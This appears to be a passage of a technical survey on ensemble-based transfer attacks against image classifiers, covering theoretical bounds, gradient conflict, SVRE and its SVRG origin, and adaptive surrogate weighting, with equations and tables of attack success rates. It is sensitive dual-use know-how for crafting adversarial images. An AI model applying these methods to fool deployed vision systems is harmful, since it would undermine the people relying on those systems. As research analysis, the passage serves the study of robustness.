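$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\ell(f(\theta;x),y)\right], \qquad L_E(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(\theta_i;x),y).$$

Here θ stands for a model's parameters and f for its output. The attacker wants a high L_P but can compute only L_E. Somewhere within the perturbation budget there is an image, x^best, with the highest possible L_P. The *transferability error* of the attacker's image x is how far it falls short of that:

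$$TE(x) = L_P(x^{best}) - L_P(x) \;\le\; 2\sup_{x'}\left|L_P(x') - L_E(x')\right| .$$

Since the attack maximises L_E, the attacker's image has at least as high an L_E as x^best. It can have a lower L_P only if L_E and L_P differ at one or both of these images. The right-hand side is twice the largest difference at any image, which is enough to cover both. A real attack stops after ten or so steps and may not reach the maximum, in which case the shortfall in L_E must be added to the bound.

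A small transferability error doesn't imply a successful attack. If no image within the budget fools many models, even x^best has a low loss, and a useless perturbation can have an error of zero. The error also concerns the average over the population, so a small error doesn't guarantee success against a particular target.

### Vulnerability and diversity

For labels of +1 and −1 and a squared loss, Yao and colleagues split the population loss into two parts, in the same way that statisticians split prediction error into bias and variance:

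$$TE(x) = L_P(x^{best}) - \underbrace{\left(\bar f(x)-y\right)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta} f(\theta;x)}_{\text{diversity}},$$

where f̄ is the average output of all models in the population. They infer that an attacker should choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse.

That advice goes beyond what the equation shows. The variance term measures how much the whole population of models disagrees about one adversarial image. Swapping one surrogate for another changes it only indirectly, by producing a different image. An equivalent equation holds for the surrogates, but it decomposes L_E, which the attacker can already compute.

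A higher squared loss also does not always mean a higher success rate. Take a population of four models and two images whose true label is +1. On the first image, all four models output −0.5, so all are wrong and the average loss is 2.25. On the second, two models output −2 and two output +1. The average output is still −0.5, but the variance adds another 2.25, which doubles the loss. By this measure the second image transfers better, although it fools only half the models.

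For more than two classes, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The models' combined prediction is then the rescaled geometric mean of their probabilities, which is what logit fusion computes. With q for that combined prediction, p_k for the prediction of surrogate k, and equal weights on K surrogates, the split becomes

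$$J_{\text{loss}} = J_{\text{logit}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_k).$$

This restates the earlier identity between loss fusion and logit fusion. An untargeted attack with loss fusion raises both vulnerability and diversity, while one with logit fusion raises only vulnerability. But logit fusion transferred better to every held-out network in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Rewarding disagreement among the surrogates didn't help there, although the two rules also differ in how much influence they give to a confident model.

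The split implies that an attacker generally can't maximise both parts at once. Yao and colleagues use this trade-off to reconcile two groups of methods, one that makes surrogates more diverse and another that reduces the variance between their gradients. This reconciliation is easy to make, because the equation is compatible with a gain from either kind of method.

### The bound

To say more, they bound the gap between L_P and L_E. The first ingredient is a version of *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of how easily a learner can fit noise. Give each surrogate a random sign σ_i, plus or minus, and look for a single image with a high loss on the plus models and a low loss on the minus models:

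$$\mathcal{R}_N = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{x}\big(\sigma_1\ell_1(x)+\dots+\sigma_N\ell_N(x)\big)\Big],$$

where ℓ_i is the loss of surrogate i. If some image can match almost any pattern of signs, an attacker can also find images that fit the quirks of the sample. For simple fully connected networks, the complexity is at most a constant times BT/√N, where B limits the size of the input and T is a product of weight norms, one for each layer. More surrogates and smaller weights both lower it.

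The second ingredient is a *Hellinger integral*, H, which compares the joint distribution of the surrogates with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It equals 1 under independence and grows with dependence. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$TE(x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma M^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{\,2+1/\gamma}\,H_{\alpha}^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1},$$

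for any α above 1. The recent mathematics is in this second term, since standard generalisation bounds require independent samples.

With realistic values, the bound is vacuous because it is larger than M, which the transferability error can never exceed. For four fully independent surrogates, 95% confidence and α = 2 (the value the paper uses in its examples), the square-root term alone is 6.5M, and the bound adds the complexity term to it. The square-root term drops below M only with more than 170 surrogates, or more than 91 with the most favourable α.

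Dependence makes matters much worse. The paper works through a simplified case in which each model has t equally likely parameter settings and f of the N models depend entirely on the others. The bound becomes

$$TE(x) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{18M^2 \ln t\cdot\frac{f}{N} + \frac{36M^2}{N}\ln\frac{4\sqrt2}{\delta}} .$$

The paper describes f as the number of models that "play a key role", but its probabilities only make sense if f counts the redundant ones, because H must equal 1 when no model depends on another. The dependence part shrinks toward zero as the ensemble grows if f grows more slowly than N, but not if a fixed fraction of the models is redundant.

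For the 64 copies, if the loss can take any value from 0 to M, the complexity term falls from M/2 for one copy to about M/20 for all 64, although the extra copies add nothing. The dependence part keeps this drop from tightening the bound, since f is 63 and f/N is nearly 1. The theorem therefore handles the thought experiment correctly, but the penalty is far too large for practical use. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has a ln t of about 22 million. By this formula, an ensemble with a single redundant model would need some 400 million other surrogates before the dependence part fell below M.

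An alternative version of the theorem replaces complexity with the mutual information between the surrogates and the adversarial image, which measures how much the image reveals about the particular models used to craft it. Mutual information is closer to the everyday idea of overfitting. The bound in this version also contains a penalty for dependence that is not divided by N.

In theory, other things being equal, more surrogates, less dependence among them and smaller weights each lower the upper bound on the transferability error, though lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The theory can't be used to predict how many points of attack success another surrogate will add, or which of two five-model ensembles is better, unless someone can calculate H for a few downloaded classifiers. It also assumes that the target comes from the same population as the surrogates. Yao and colleagues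 extend the theorem to targets of a different design by redefining the population as, for instance, all models with a low error rate. This definition includes the target, but it doesn't make the models in a repository a fair sample of the population.

### Experiments with 54 small networks

The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, the researchers used six architectures: three fully connected networks and three CNNs, with one to three hidden or convolutional layers. They trained each architecture with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which gave 54 models. The held-out target was a ResNet-18, which was deeper than any of these models but trained on the same dataset.

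Over 20 steps of MI-FGSM, the attack success rate and the loss rose steadily on all three datasets. The variance of the models' outputs was only about a tenth as large as the loss and followed no consistent pattern. It rose and then fell on the two MNIST datasets. On CIFAR-10, it rose for the fully connected networks, but for the CNNs it fell under weak weight decay and rose under strong weight decay.

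The researchers also enlarged the ensemble step by step, up to 18 models. Attack success rose with the number of models on every dataset, which supports the advice to use more surrogates. The results are poor evidence that diversity helps. On CIFAR-10, diversity sometimes fell as success rose, and it was about a hundredth the size of vulnerability, too small to affect the outcome much.

The advice about complexity has more direct support. When the researchers capped the size of the surrogates' weights, average accuracy under attack was 92.1% at the tightest cap, 77.9% at a moderate one and 80.5% at the loosest. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the moderate cap worked better than either extreme. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned VGG-16, Inception v3 and Visformer, a transformer hybrid, with a loss that shrinks the weights. MI-FGSM's success on the five held-out targets rose by 0.7 to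 2.9 points. However, smaller weights may not fully explain this gain, because Inception v3's weights shrank by barely 1.5% and fine-tuning with a new loss also changes other properties of a network.

### Gradient alignment and smoothness

A rival explanation does not assume a population of models. *TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) bounds the transfer between two given models, F and G, using the cosine between their loss gradients, S, and the models' *smoothness*. A model is β-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance between two images, so a linear loss has β = 0.

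For a targeted attack, the probability that both models classify the clean image correctly and then return the target class is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+S_{\max})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here ξ is a model's average loss on clean images, ℓ_min the lowest loss that either model assigns to the target class on a clean image, B the largest gradient length, ε the Euclidean length of the perturbation and S_max the largest cosine at any image. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. No direction can align better than that with both gradients at once, so models with very different gradients are hard to fool with one small step. The effect in the formula is modest, since going from identical gradients to orthogonal ones only reduces the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71.

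The matching lower bound has the form C − k√(1 − S_min), where S_min is the smallest cosine at any image. Given the constants, the bound can exceed zero in practice only when S_min is above 0.5. Liu and colleagues measured far smaller average cosines between ImageNet networks, so the bound does not guarantee any transfer between such models.

Smoothness also bears on why such networks can nevertheless have closely matching decision boundaries. Two models that are not smooth can have orthogonal gradients almost everywhere and still have boundaries that lie side by side. Orthogonal gradients limit transfer only between smooth models. (The Common Weakness Attack also starts from an expansion of the loss, but takes it to second order.)

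Yang and colleagues trained ensembles to prevent attacks from transferring between members, then attacked each ensemble as a whole with full access. On CIFAR-10, under a 50-step attack with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ensemble trained only for orthogonal gradients had 0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on gradient length raised this to 15.7%, and enforcing smoothness in a neighbourhood of each image raised it to 50.5%. Against single-step FGSM with a budget of 0.02, the ensemble trained only for orthogonal gradients did better than the one smoothed around each image (56.1% against 44.2%), as expected if its gradients were misleading only near the original image. Smoothing also makes each network harder to fool by itself, so these figures don't isolate the effect on transfer.

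In this analysis, more similar gradients improve transfer, since both bounds rise with the cosine between them. Yao and colleagues mistakenly report the opposite in their survey of earlier theory.

### The largest disagreement between models

Zhao and colleagues dispense with sampling altogether. They assume a set 𝓗 of all classifiers that do the task well, which contains the surrogate h_s and the target h_b. If a perturbed image fails on the target, then either it failed on the surrogate or the two models disagree about it. Their disagreement can't exceed the largest disagreement between any two members of the set, so

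$$\mathcal{E}(h_b) \le \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h_s) + \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \hat{\mathcal{E}}(h,h') + \Omega,$$

where 𝓔 is the attack's error rate and Ω a small correction for having tested a finite number of images. This needs neither independence nor random draws, and the number of surrogates doesn't appear.

The drawback is that the worst case may be very bad. High accuracy on natural images does not determine what a classifier does with perturbed ones. Adversarially trained networks classify natural images well, so they would seem to belong in 𝓗. The researchers' full method succeeded in 0.9% of cases against one such ResNet-50 with a budget of 16, compared with over 90% against ordinary networks. If 𝓗 contains both kinds, the largest disagreement is close to its maximum and the bound provides almost no information.

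The method, M3D, approximates the worst case with two surrogates that start as copies of the same trained network. It then trains them to make predictions that differ as much as possible on adversarial images while still classifying clean ones correctly. At the same time, it trains a generator, a network that turns any image into an adversarial one, to make both surrogates predict the target class and to remove the difference between their predictions. The table shows targeted success with ResNet-50 surrogates.

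| Held-out target | One fixed surrogate | Two trainable surrogates | Two surrogates trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 76.9% | 92.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.7% | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.4% | 79.5% | 93.9% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 78.9% | 80.2% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet | 24.2% | 31.5% | 65.4% |

Using two surrogates instead of one added 1 to 7 points, and making the two disagree added another 9 to 34. Both surrogates keep changing during training, so the generator trains against many versions of them, and the results in the last column don't strictly come from a two-model ensemble.

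### Shared but fragile features

The remaining account concerns what models learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature f is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robustly useful* if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

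$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

*Non-robust* features help to classify natural images, but a small perturbation can reverse what they indicate. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so separately trained models are likely to learn similar non-robust ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature will affect every model that has learned it.

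The evidence comes from a dataset that Ilyas and colleagues deliberately mislabelled. For each training image, they chose another class t, perturbed the image slightly until a standard classifier predicted t, and stored it with the label t. Nearly every label looks wrong to a person, yet a network trained only on these images classified the original, unperturbed test images with good accuracy. The perturbations must have carried information about the real classes, not just quirks of the classifier used to make them.

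On this view, a perturbation made on one model can exploit shared features as well as that model's peculiarities, and nothing in the attack favours the shared ones. With several surrogates, exploiting one model's peculiarities does not help fool the others, so the attack is more likely to rely on features they have in common. This extends the account of Ilyas and colleagues, who did not test ensemble attacks.

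The philosophical essay *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) credits the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues with finally explaining transfer between different architectures and training sets. Their own claim was more cautious. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who constructed some that do not exploit non-robust features.

### Where the predictions differ

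Zhao and colleagues used two surrogates with the same design and the same starting weights, and the second surrogate helped little until the researchers trained the two to disagree. If an ensemble helped only as a statistical sample, two such similar models should be of little use, but sample size doesn't explain the gain from training, because the models were trained to disagree rather than drawn from a population. The discrepancy account predicts this gain directly. The features account is compatible with it, because a surrogate that has to disagree about the current adversarial images may stop relying on the features they exploit, which forces the generator to find others.

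The accounts also differ on which targets should be difficult. If shared features matter most, the target's training should affect success more than its architecture does. Zhao and colleagues' tests on variants of ResNet-50 fit this prediction well. With the same surrogate design and budget of 16, their method succeeded in 65.4% of cases against the network trained only on stylised images and in 95.6% against one trained on both stylised and ordinary images. Its success against adversarially trained versions ranged from 0.9% to 67.1%, depending on the type and strength of their training. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts low success against these versions because adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features.

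However, a different training set or adversarial training also changes a network's gradients and smoothness, so the same failures could follow from Yang and colleagues' account. Testing one account against the other would require targets that have learned different features but whose gradients are equally similar to the surrogates', and none of these papers reports such a test. The mislabelled dataset favours the features account on one point, because similar gradients alone would not explain how a new network could learn the real classes from the perturbations.

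## Conflicting gradients and variance reduction

To fool several surrogates, a perturbation has to raise all their losses, but their gradients point in different directions. Following the average gradient therefore raises each surrogate's loss less than following that surrogate's own gradient would. Several attacks since 2021 are designed to reduce this disagreement between gradients, on the view that it is the main weakness of plain averaging.

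### Direction, size and spread

Researchers usually measure how well two gradients agree by their cosine:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}.$$

*Gradient conflict* means that the surrogates' gradients point in different or opposed directions, so their cosines are low or negative. The cosine reported for two models is normally an average over many images. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024), for example, averages over a whole test set, which hides any images on which the two models' gradients point in opposite directions.

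Researchers set the threshold for conflict differently. Zhang and colleagues count a conflict only when the signs of one surrogate's gradient have a negative inner product with the mean of the other gradients. By that test, gradients at right angles do not conflict. Others treat any low cosine similarity as a problem.

Gradient conflict is separate from scale imbalance, since multiplying a gradient by ten leaves all its cosines unchanged. It is also separate from the variance between models, which is the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean ḡ:

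$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\|g_k-\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\|g_k\|^2 - \|\bar g\|^2 .$$

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, make the same distinction for the gradients that arise in training a network. They use one measure built only from cosines and another that sums the variance of every component and so also depends on size. Three pairs of gradients show how the quantities can part ways:

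| Two gradients | Cosine | Length of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (10, 0) | 1 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The pair with by far the largest variance has no conflict at all. A method that reduces variance therefore doesn't necessarily reduce conflict.

### Averaging gradients at right angles

The 2016 measurements found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly orthogonal, so the exactly orthogonal case is a useful starting point. Let K gradients have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. In the squared length of their sum, every cross term is zero and K ones remain, so the sum has length √K. Dividing by K gives the mean, and the cosine with any one member follows:

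$$\|\bar g\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}, \qquad \cos(\bar g, g_k) = \frac{g_k\cdot\bar g}{\|\bar g\|} = \frac{1/K}{1/\sqrt K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}.$$

Both values are 0.5 with 4 models and 0.125 with 64. With 4 models, a small step along the mean gradient therefore raises each surrogate's loss half as much as an equally long step along that surrogate's own gradient. With 64, it raises the loss an eighth as much.

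The sign step of FGSM and its successors has a similar drawback. If the gradient entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the sign of the mean at a given pixel agrees with the sign of any one surrogate's gradient 67% of the time for 4 models and 54% of the time for 64. Although 54% is only slightly better than chance, the small advantage adds up over 150,528 pixel values.

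None of these gradients opposes another, so the mean is short because averaging dilutes each model's contribution. No other direction has a larger minimum cosine with the gradients. The squared cosines of any direction with K orthogonal gradients sum to at most 1, so the smallest cosine can't exceed 1/√K, and the plain mean reaches that limit with every gradient.

Real gradients are not quite orthogonal, and a slight shared component changes the picture for large ensembles. Suppose that every pair of models has the same small cosine c, including pairs made up of a surrogate and the held-out target. The mean then has a cosine of

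$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

with each surrogate and c/s with the target. The table uses c = 0.03, which is within the range measured in 2016.

| Surrogates | Cosine of the mean with each surrogate | Cosine of the mean with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

As the ensemble grows, the mean gradient's cosine with each surrogate's gradient falls and its cosine with the target's gradient rises, and both approach √c, or 0.17. This happens because the parts of the gradients specific to each surrogate average out, leaving the part they share. Equal cosines are an idealisation, but they show that a short mean gradient, poorly aligned with every surrogate's, can still be a better direction for transfer than any single surrogate's gradient.

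Some methods try to improve on the mean by editing the gradients before combining them. When Zhang and colleagues detect a negative inner product between gradients, they orthogonalise one to remove the part that opposes the others. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) stacks the surrogates' gradients and extracts their leading singular vectors, the directions that account for most of the gradients' content. If gradients of equal length are orthogonal, all singular values are equal and no direction stands out. If every pair instead has the same small positive cosine, the leading singular vector points along the plain mean. Such editing can therefore help only if some surrogates agree more than others or some pairs oppose each other.

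### How SVRE works

In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021, presented at CVPR 2022), Xiong, Lin and colleagues computed the signed gradients of several networks for one sampled image and found very low cosine similarities between them. They argued that plain averaging ignores this variation and so overfits the ensemble. Their attack, SVRE, uses two nested loops and collects gradients at a series of nearby images before each step.

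The outer loop starts from the current adversarial image x_t and computes the gradient of the whole ensemble, g^ens, as a plain attack would. The inner loop then starts from a copy of that image, x̃_0 = x_t, and repeats the following M times:

1. Pick one surrogate k at random.
2. Compute its gradient at the inner image x̃_m and again at the outer image x_t.
3. Correct the inner gradient by the amount by which surrogate k differed from the ensemble at the outer image:

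$$\tilde g_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m) - \left(\nabla_x J_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\right).$$

4. Add the result to an inner momentum, G̃, which starts at zero in each outer iteration, and move the inner image by β in the direction of its sign:

$$\tilde G_{m+1} = \mu_2 \tilde G_m + \tilde g_m, \qquad \tilde x_{m+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{\tilde x_m + \beta\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\right\}.$$

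When the inner loop ends, the attack discards the inner image and keeps only the accumulated gradient. It adds this to the outer momentum, G_{t+1} = μ₁G_t + G̃_M, and moves the outer adversarial image by α in the direction of the sign of G_{t+1}. Unlike MI-FGSM, the published algorithm doesn't divide gradients by their L1 norm in either loop, so steps with large gradients contribute more to the momentum.

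An example with two pixels and two surrogates shows the effect of the correction. At the outer image, surrogate A has the gradient (3, 1) and surrogate B has (−1, 3). The two gradients are orthogonal and equally long, and their mean is (1, 2). The inner loop happens to draw A once and then B twice, and B's gradient changes as the inner image moves.

| Inner step | Surrogate drawn | Its gradient now | Its gradient at the outer image | Corrected gradient | Running sum, corrected | Running sum, uncorrected |
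|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | B | (−2, 2) | (−1, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | B | (−2, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) | (1, 5) | (−1, 6) |

In the second step, for instance, B's gradient has changed by (−1, −1) from its value at the outer image. Adding this change to the ensemble gradient (1, 2) gives (0, 1).

The first corrected gradient equals the ensemble gradient, whichever surrogate the attack draws, because the inner and outer images are still identical. After two steps the attack has drawn each surrogate once, so the corrections cancel and the two running sums agree. They differ after the third step, when the uncorrected sum turns negative for the first pixel only because the attack has drawn B twice and A once.

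### Settings, cost and published results

Xiong and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten outer steps. Both step sizes were 1.6, and both decay factors were 1. They set the number of inner steps, M, to four times the number of surrogates, so an ensemble of four used 16. They averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

With four surrogates, each outer iteration requires 4 gradients for the ensemble and 2 × 16 for the inner loop. The total of 36 is nine times that of the plain attack, or 360 instead of 40 over the whole attack. The inner loop repeatedly recomputes the same four gradients at the outer image, which an attacker could store instead. With loss fusion, this would leave 4 + 16 = 20 gradients per iteration.

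The surrogates were Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a ResNet (152 layers in the paper's text, 101 in its tables). The baseline was a plain average of the surrogates' logits. The table gives average success rates in three tests. One attacked each of the four networks with the other three as surrogates. The other two used all four as surrogates, one against three networks with ensemble adversarial training and one against nine further defences. The researchers combined both ensemble methods with five base attacks. TIM smooths the gradient to imitate attacking many shifted copies of the image, DIM randomly resizes and pads the image, and SI averages over rescaled copies.

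| Base attack | Held-out normal network: plain / SVRE | Adversarially trained: plain / SVRE | Nine defences: plain / SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8% / 79.0% | 22.4% / 34.1% | 29.4% / 40.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 84.1% / 93.6% | 44.0% / 54.2% | 48.8% / 56.0% |
| TIM | 86.0% / 91.3% | 67.1% / 84.4% | 64.2% / 77.4% |
| TI-DIM | 93.3% / 96.1% | 83.1% / 93.0% | 77.0% / 86.1% |
| SI-TI-DIM | 97.1% / 98.4% | 94.4% / 97.4% | 89.8% / 93.6% |

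SVRE did better in every comparison. With MI-FGSM, it reduced the failure rate on held-out normal networks from 15.9% to 6.4%. Both methods fooled the surrogates themselves in over 98% of cases, so they differ almost entirely in how well their examples transfer. Wang and colleagues also report high success rates for SVRE in their benchmark.

The I-FGSM row overstates SVRE's benefit, because the SVRE version accumulates gradients in its inner loop while the plain version has no momentum. Adding momentum alone raises the plain attack from 62.8% to 84.1%, a larger gain than SVRE gives I-FGSM.

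To test whether the rest of the improvement came from using nine times the computation, the researchers ran the plain MI-FGSM attack for more iterations, up to the same 360 gradients. Its success on unseen models gradually fell as the iterations increased, and a wide gap remained at 360 gradients. Adding plain steps therefore doesn't provide the benefit of the inner loop. The result doesn't show which part of the inner loop is responsible, because the paper varies only the loop's length and step size and never runs the loop without the correction. Success peaked at about 16 inner steps, and the best step size depended on the base attack.

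### The optimiser behind the name

SVRE takes its correction from stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), which *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction* (Johnson and Zhang, 2013) introduced for training models whose loss is a sum of many terms. If a training loss averages the losses on 50,000 examples, each step of full gradient descent requires 50,000 gradient computations. Stochastic gradient descent requires only one, on a randomly drawn example, but the resulting noise forces the learning rate to shrink and slows the final approach to the minimum.

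SVRG occasionally computes the full gradient at a snapshot of the parameters. Between snapshots, it draws one example at a time and corrects that example's gradient by adding the full gradient at the snapshot and subtracting the example's own gradient there. The correction averages to zero over all examples, so it doesn't bias the step. As both the snapshot and the current parameters approach the minimum, the correction cancels more and more of the noise. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Johnson and Zhang prove that SVRG converges geometrically at a constant learning rate.

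This problem hardly exists with four surrogates, because the full gradient takes only four computations and the plain ensemble attack uses it at every step, so there is no sampling noise. SVRE introduces such noise by drawing single surrogates in its inner loop, then corrects for it. The correction doesn't change the four gradients at x_t, so it doesn't reduce the disagreement that Xiong and colleagues measured.

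SVRG also has a different aim from the attacker's, since it is meant to reach a minimum of the training loss sooner. For the attacker, the equivalent is a high loss on the surrogates. The plain attack already achieves this, and running it for more steps reduced transfer. SVRG's convergence theorem therefore gives no reason to expect better results on an unseen model.

Even as a way of reducing noise, the correction works only if a model's gradient changes little between the snapshot and the current point. Let σ² be the variance across surrogates of one gradient component, the same at both images, and let ρ be the correlation between its values at the two images. Then

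$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\tilde g_m\right) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

which is below σ² only if ρ exceeds one half. For smaller ρ, the correction adds noise.

*On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (2018) reports that applying SVRG to deep convolutional networks in a straightforward way fails. When Yin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes through the data), SVRG lowered the gradient variance in the first five epochs, then raised it well above that of ordinary training. The best strength for SVRG's correction was about 1 for logistic regression, 0.6 for a two-layer network and 0.4 for a four-layer one, whereas standard SVRG always uses 1. A correction that started weaker and faded to zero avoided this increase in variance.

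SVRE also uses the full correction throughout. It updates the image rather than the network's parameters, so these values don't carry over directly, but its inner steps are large. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction by 1.6 per step reaches the limit of 16 after ten of the loop's sixteen steps. A surrogate's gradient at that limit may have little in common with its gradient at the outer image. Xiong and colleagues don't report the correlation between these two gradients or test a weaker correction.

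The correction averages to zero over the surrogates only if g^ens is the average of their separate gradients, as in loss fusion, but the algorithm permits any of the three fusion rules. With logit fusion, every corrected gradient contains a constant extra term, the difference between the logit-fusion and loss-fusion gradients at x_t, so the estimate is no longer unbiased.

### What the inner loop adds

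If the analogy with SVRG doesn't explain SVRE's results, its inner loop must be doing something else. Rearranging the correction suggests what:

$$\tilde g_m = g^{ens} + \left(\nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m) - \nabla_x J_k(x_t)\right).$$

Each inner step of SVRE uses the ensemble gradient plus the change in one surrogate's gradient since the outer image. If the losses were linear, that change would be zero and every inner step would use the ensemble gradient. SVRE would then take the same first step as the plain attack, with nine times the computation. Any gain must therefore come from the curvature of the losses, which the inner loop samples at up to sixteen points before the attack updates the outer image. In effect, the attack fits its step to the region the image is about to enter.

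The correction itself may contribute little. With an inner decay factor of 1 and n_k draws of surrogate k, the accumulated gradient is

$$\tilde G_M = \sum_{m}\nabla_x J_{k_m}(\tilde x_m) \;-\; \sum_k n_k\left(\nabla_x J_k(x_t)-g^{ens}\right).$$

Under loss fusion, the second sum is zero if the attack draws every surrogate equally often, so it compensates for uneven draws. Uneven draws are common. With 16 draws from four surrogates, each count typically differs from 4 by about 1.7. Visiting the surrogates in rotation would achieve the same balance without any correction. If the correction were kept, it would affect the total only indirectly, by changing the path of the inner image.

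Two other attacks make it more plausible that the successive steps matter most. The sequential attack that Zhang and colleagues tested uses one surrogate per step with no correction, and it beat all three fusion rules. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the Common Weakness Attack (CWA) in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*. Its inner loop also moves the image along one surrogate's gradient after another without SVRE's correction. They derive it as a way to increase the dot products between the surrogates' gradients, which is a direct attempt to reduce conflict. They also argue that reducing variance alone doesn't necessarily improve transfer, citing the *TRS* analysis. Neither comparison is conclusive, because these attacks differ from SVRE in other ways too.

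Tang et al. (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, question the aim of reducing variance and argue that an attack should preserve the diversity among the perturbations that different surrogates produce.

### The shrinking average

Most of these experiments used three or four surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the 2016 attack, tested larger ensembles in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They ran targeted attacks for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 models and measured the average size of the ensemble's gradient at the resulting images. With MI-FGSM, this average shrank towards zero as they added models, which they describe as "complete optimization stagnation". They attribute it to gradient conflict, conjecturing that the gradients of normally trained models point in more or less random directions.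 They recommend SVRE or CWA, which they say avoid the problem.

The mean gradient gets shorter as surrogates are added even when their gradients are orthogonal, so that no two oppose each other. With thirty orthogonal gradients of equal length, the mean is 1/√30, or about 18%, of the length of one. If each pair instead has a small positive cosine similarity c, the mean's length levels off at √c times the length of one gradient. A shrinking mean therefore doesn't show that the surrogates' gradients conflict.

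The size of the gradient also depends on how far the attack has progressed. In a targeted attack with cross-entropy and logit fusion, the gradient goes to zero as the fused probability of the target class approaches one, even if some surrogates are not fooled. Liu and colleagues describe MI-FGSM as backpropagating through the sum of the logits. If they did not divide by the number of models, each additional model would tend to make the fused prediction more extreme and the gradient smaller, regardless of the angles between the surrogates' gradients. Reporting the cosines of those angles alongside the gradient sizes would have distinguished these explanations.

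A small gradient does not stop MI-FGSM either, because the L1 normalisation and the sign step both discard the gradient's size. Every pixel value with non-zero momentum still moves by the full step α unless it has reached the limit. Conflicting gradients can therefore harm the attack only through the step's direction, by making the sign at many pixels depend on a narrow majority of the surrogates.

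In the 2024 paper, MI-FGSM's average success rate on the held-out models with "cat" as the target class still rose as the ensemble grew, which is further evidence against complete stagnation. The rate remained below those of SVRE and CWA, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient conflict. But they compare the attacks at equal numbers of surrogates, not equal numbers of gradient computations, and SVRE with its original settings computes nine times as many gradients per step as MI-FGSM.

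## Weights that adapt to the models, the image or the target

Plain averaging gives every surrogate the same ensemble weight, and the winning entries in the 2017 competition used weights fixed in advance. Later methods compute the weights for each image, and often recompute them at each step. Some base the weights on the surrogates' losses, and others on how well a perturbation made on one surrogate works on the rest. A few query the target and adjust the weights based on its outputs, so they no longer rely on transfer alone.

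A method that adapts its weights should produce noticeably unequal ones, since otherwise it is only averaging with extra computation. Its success rate should also fall when the attacker goes back to equal weights.

### Balancing the losses

Equal weights fail most clearly with object detectors, which locate and label the objects in an image. Detectors of different designs add up different terms in their losses. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, the loss of one detector, YOLOv3, was nearly 60 times that of another, Faster R-CNN. The attack in that paper therefore sets the weight of surrogate i from the losses of all N surrogates on the original image:

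$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}.$$

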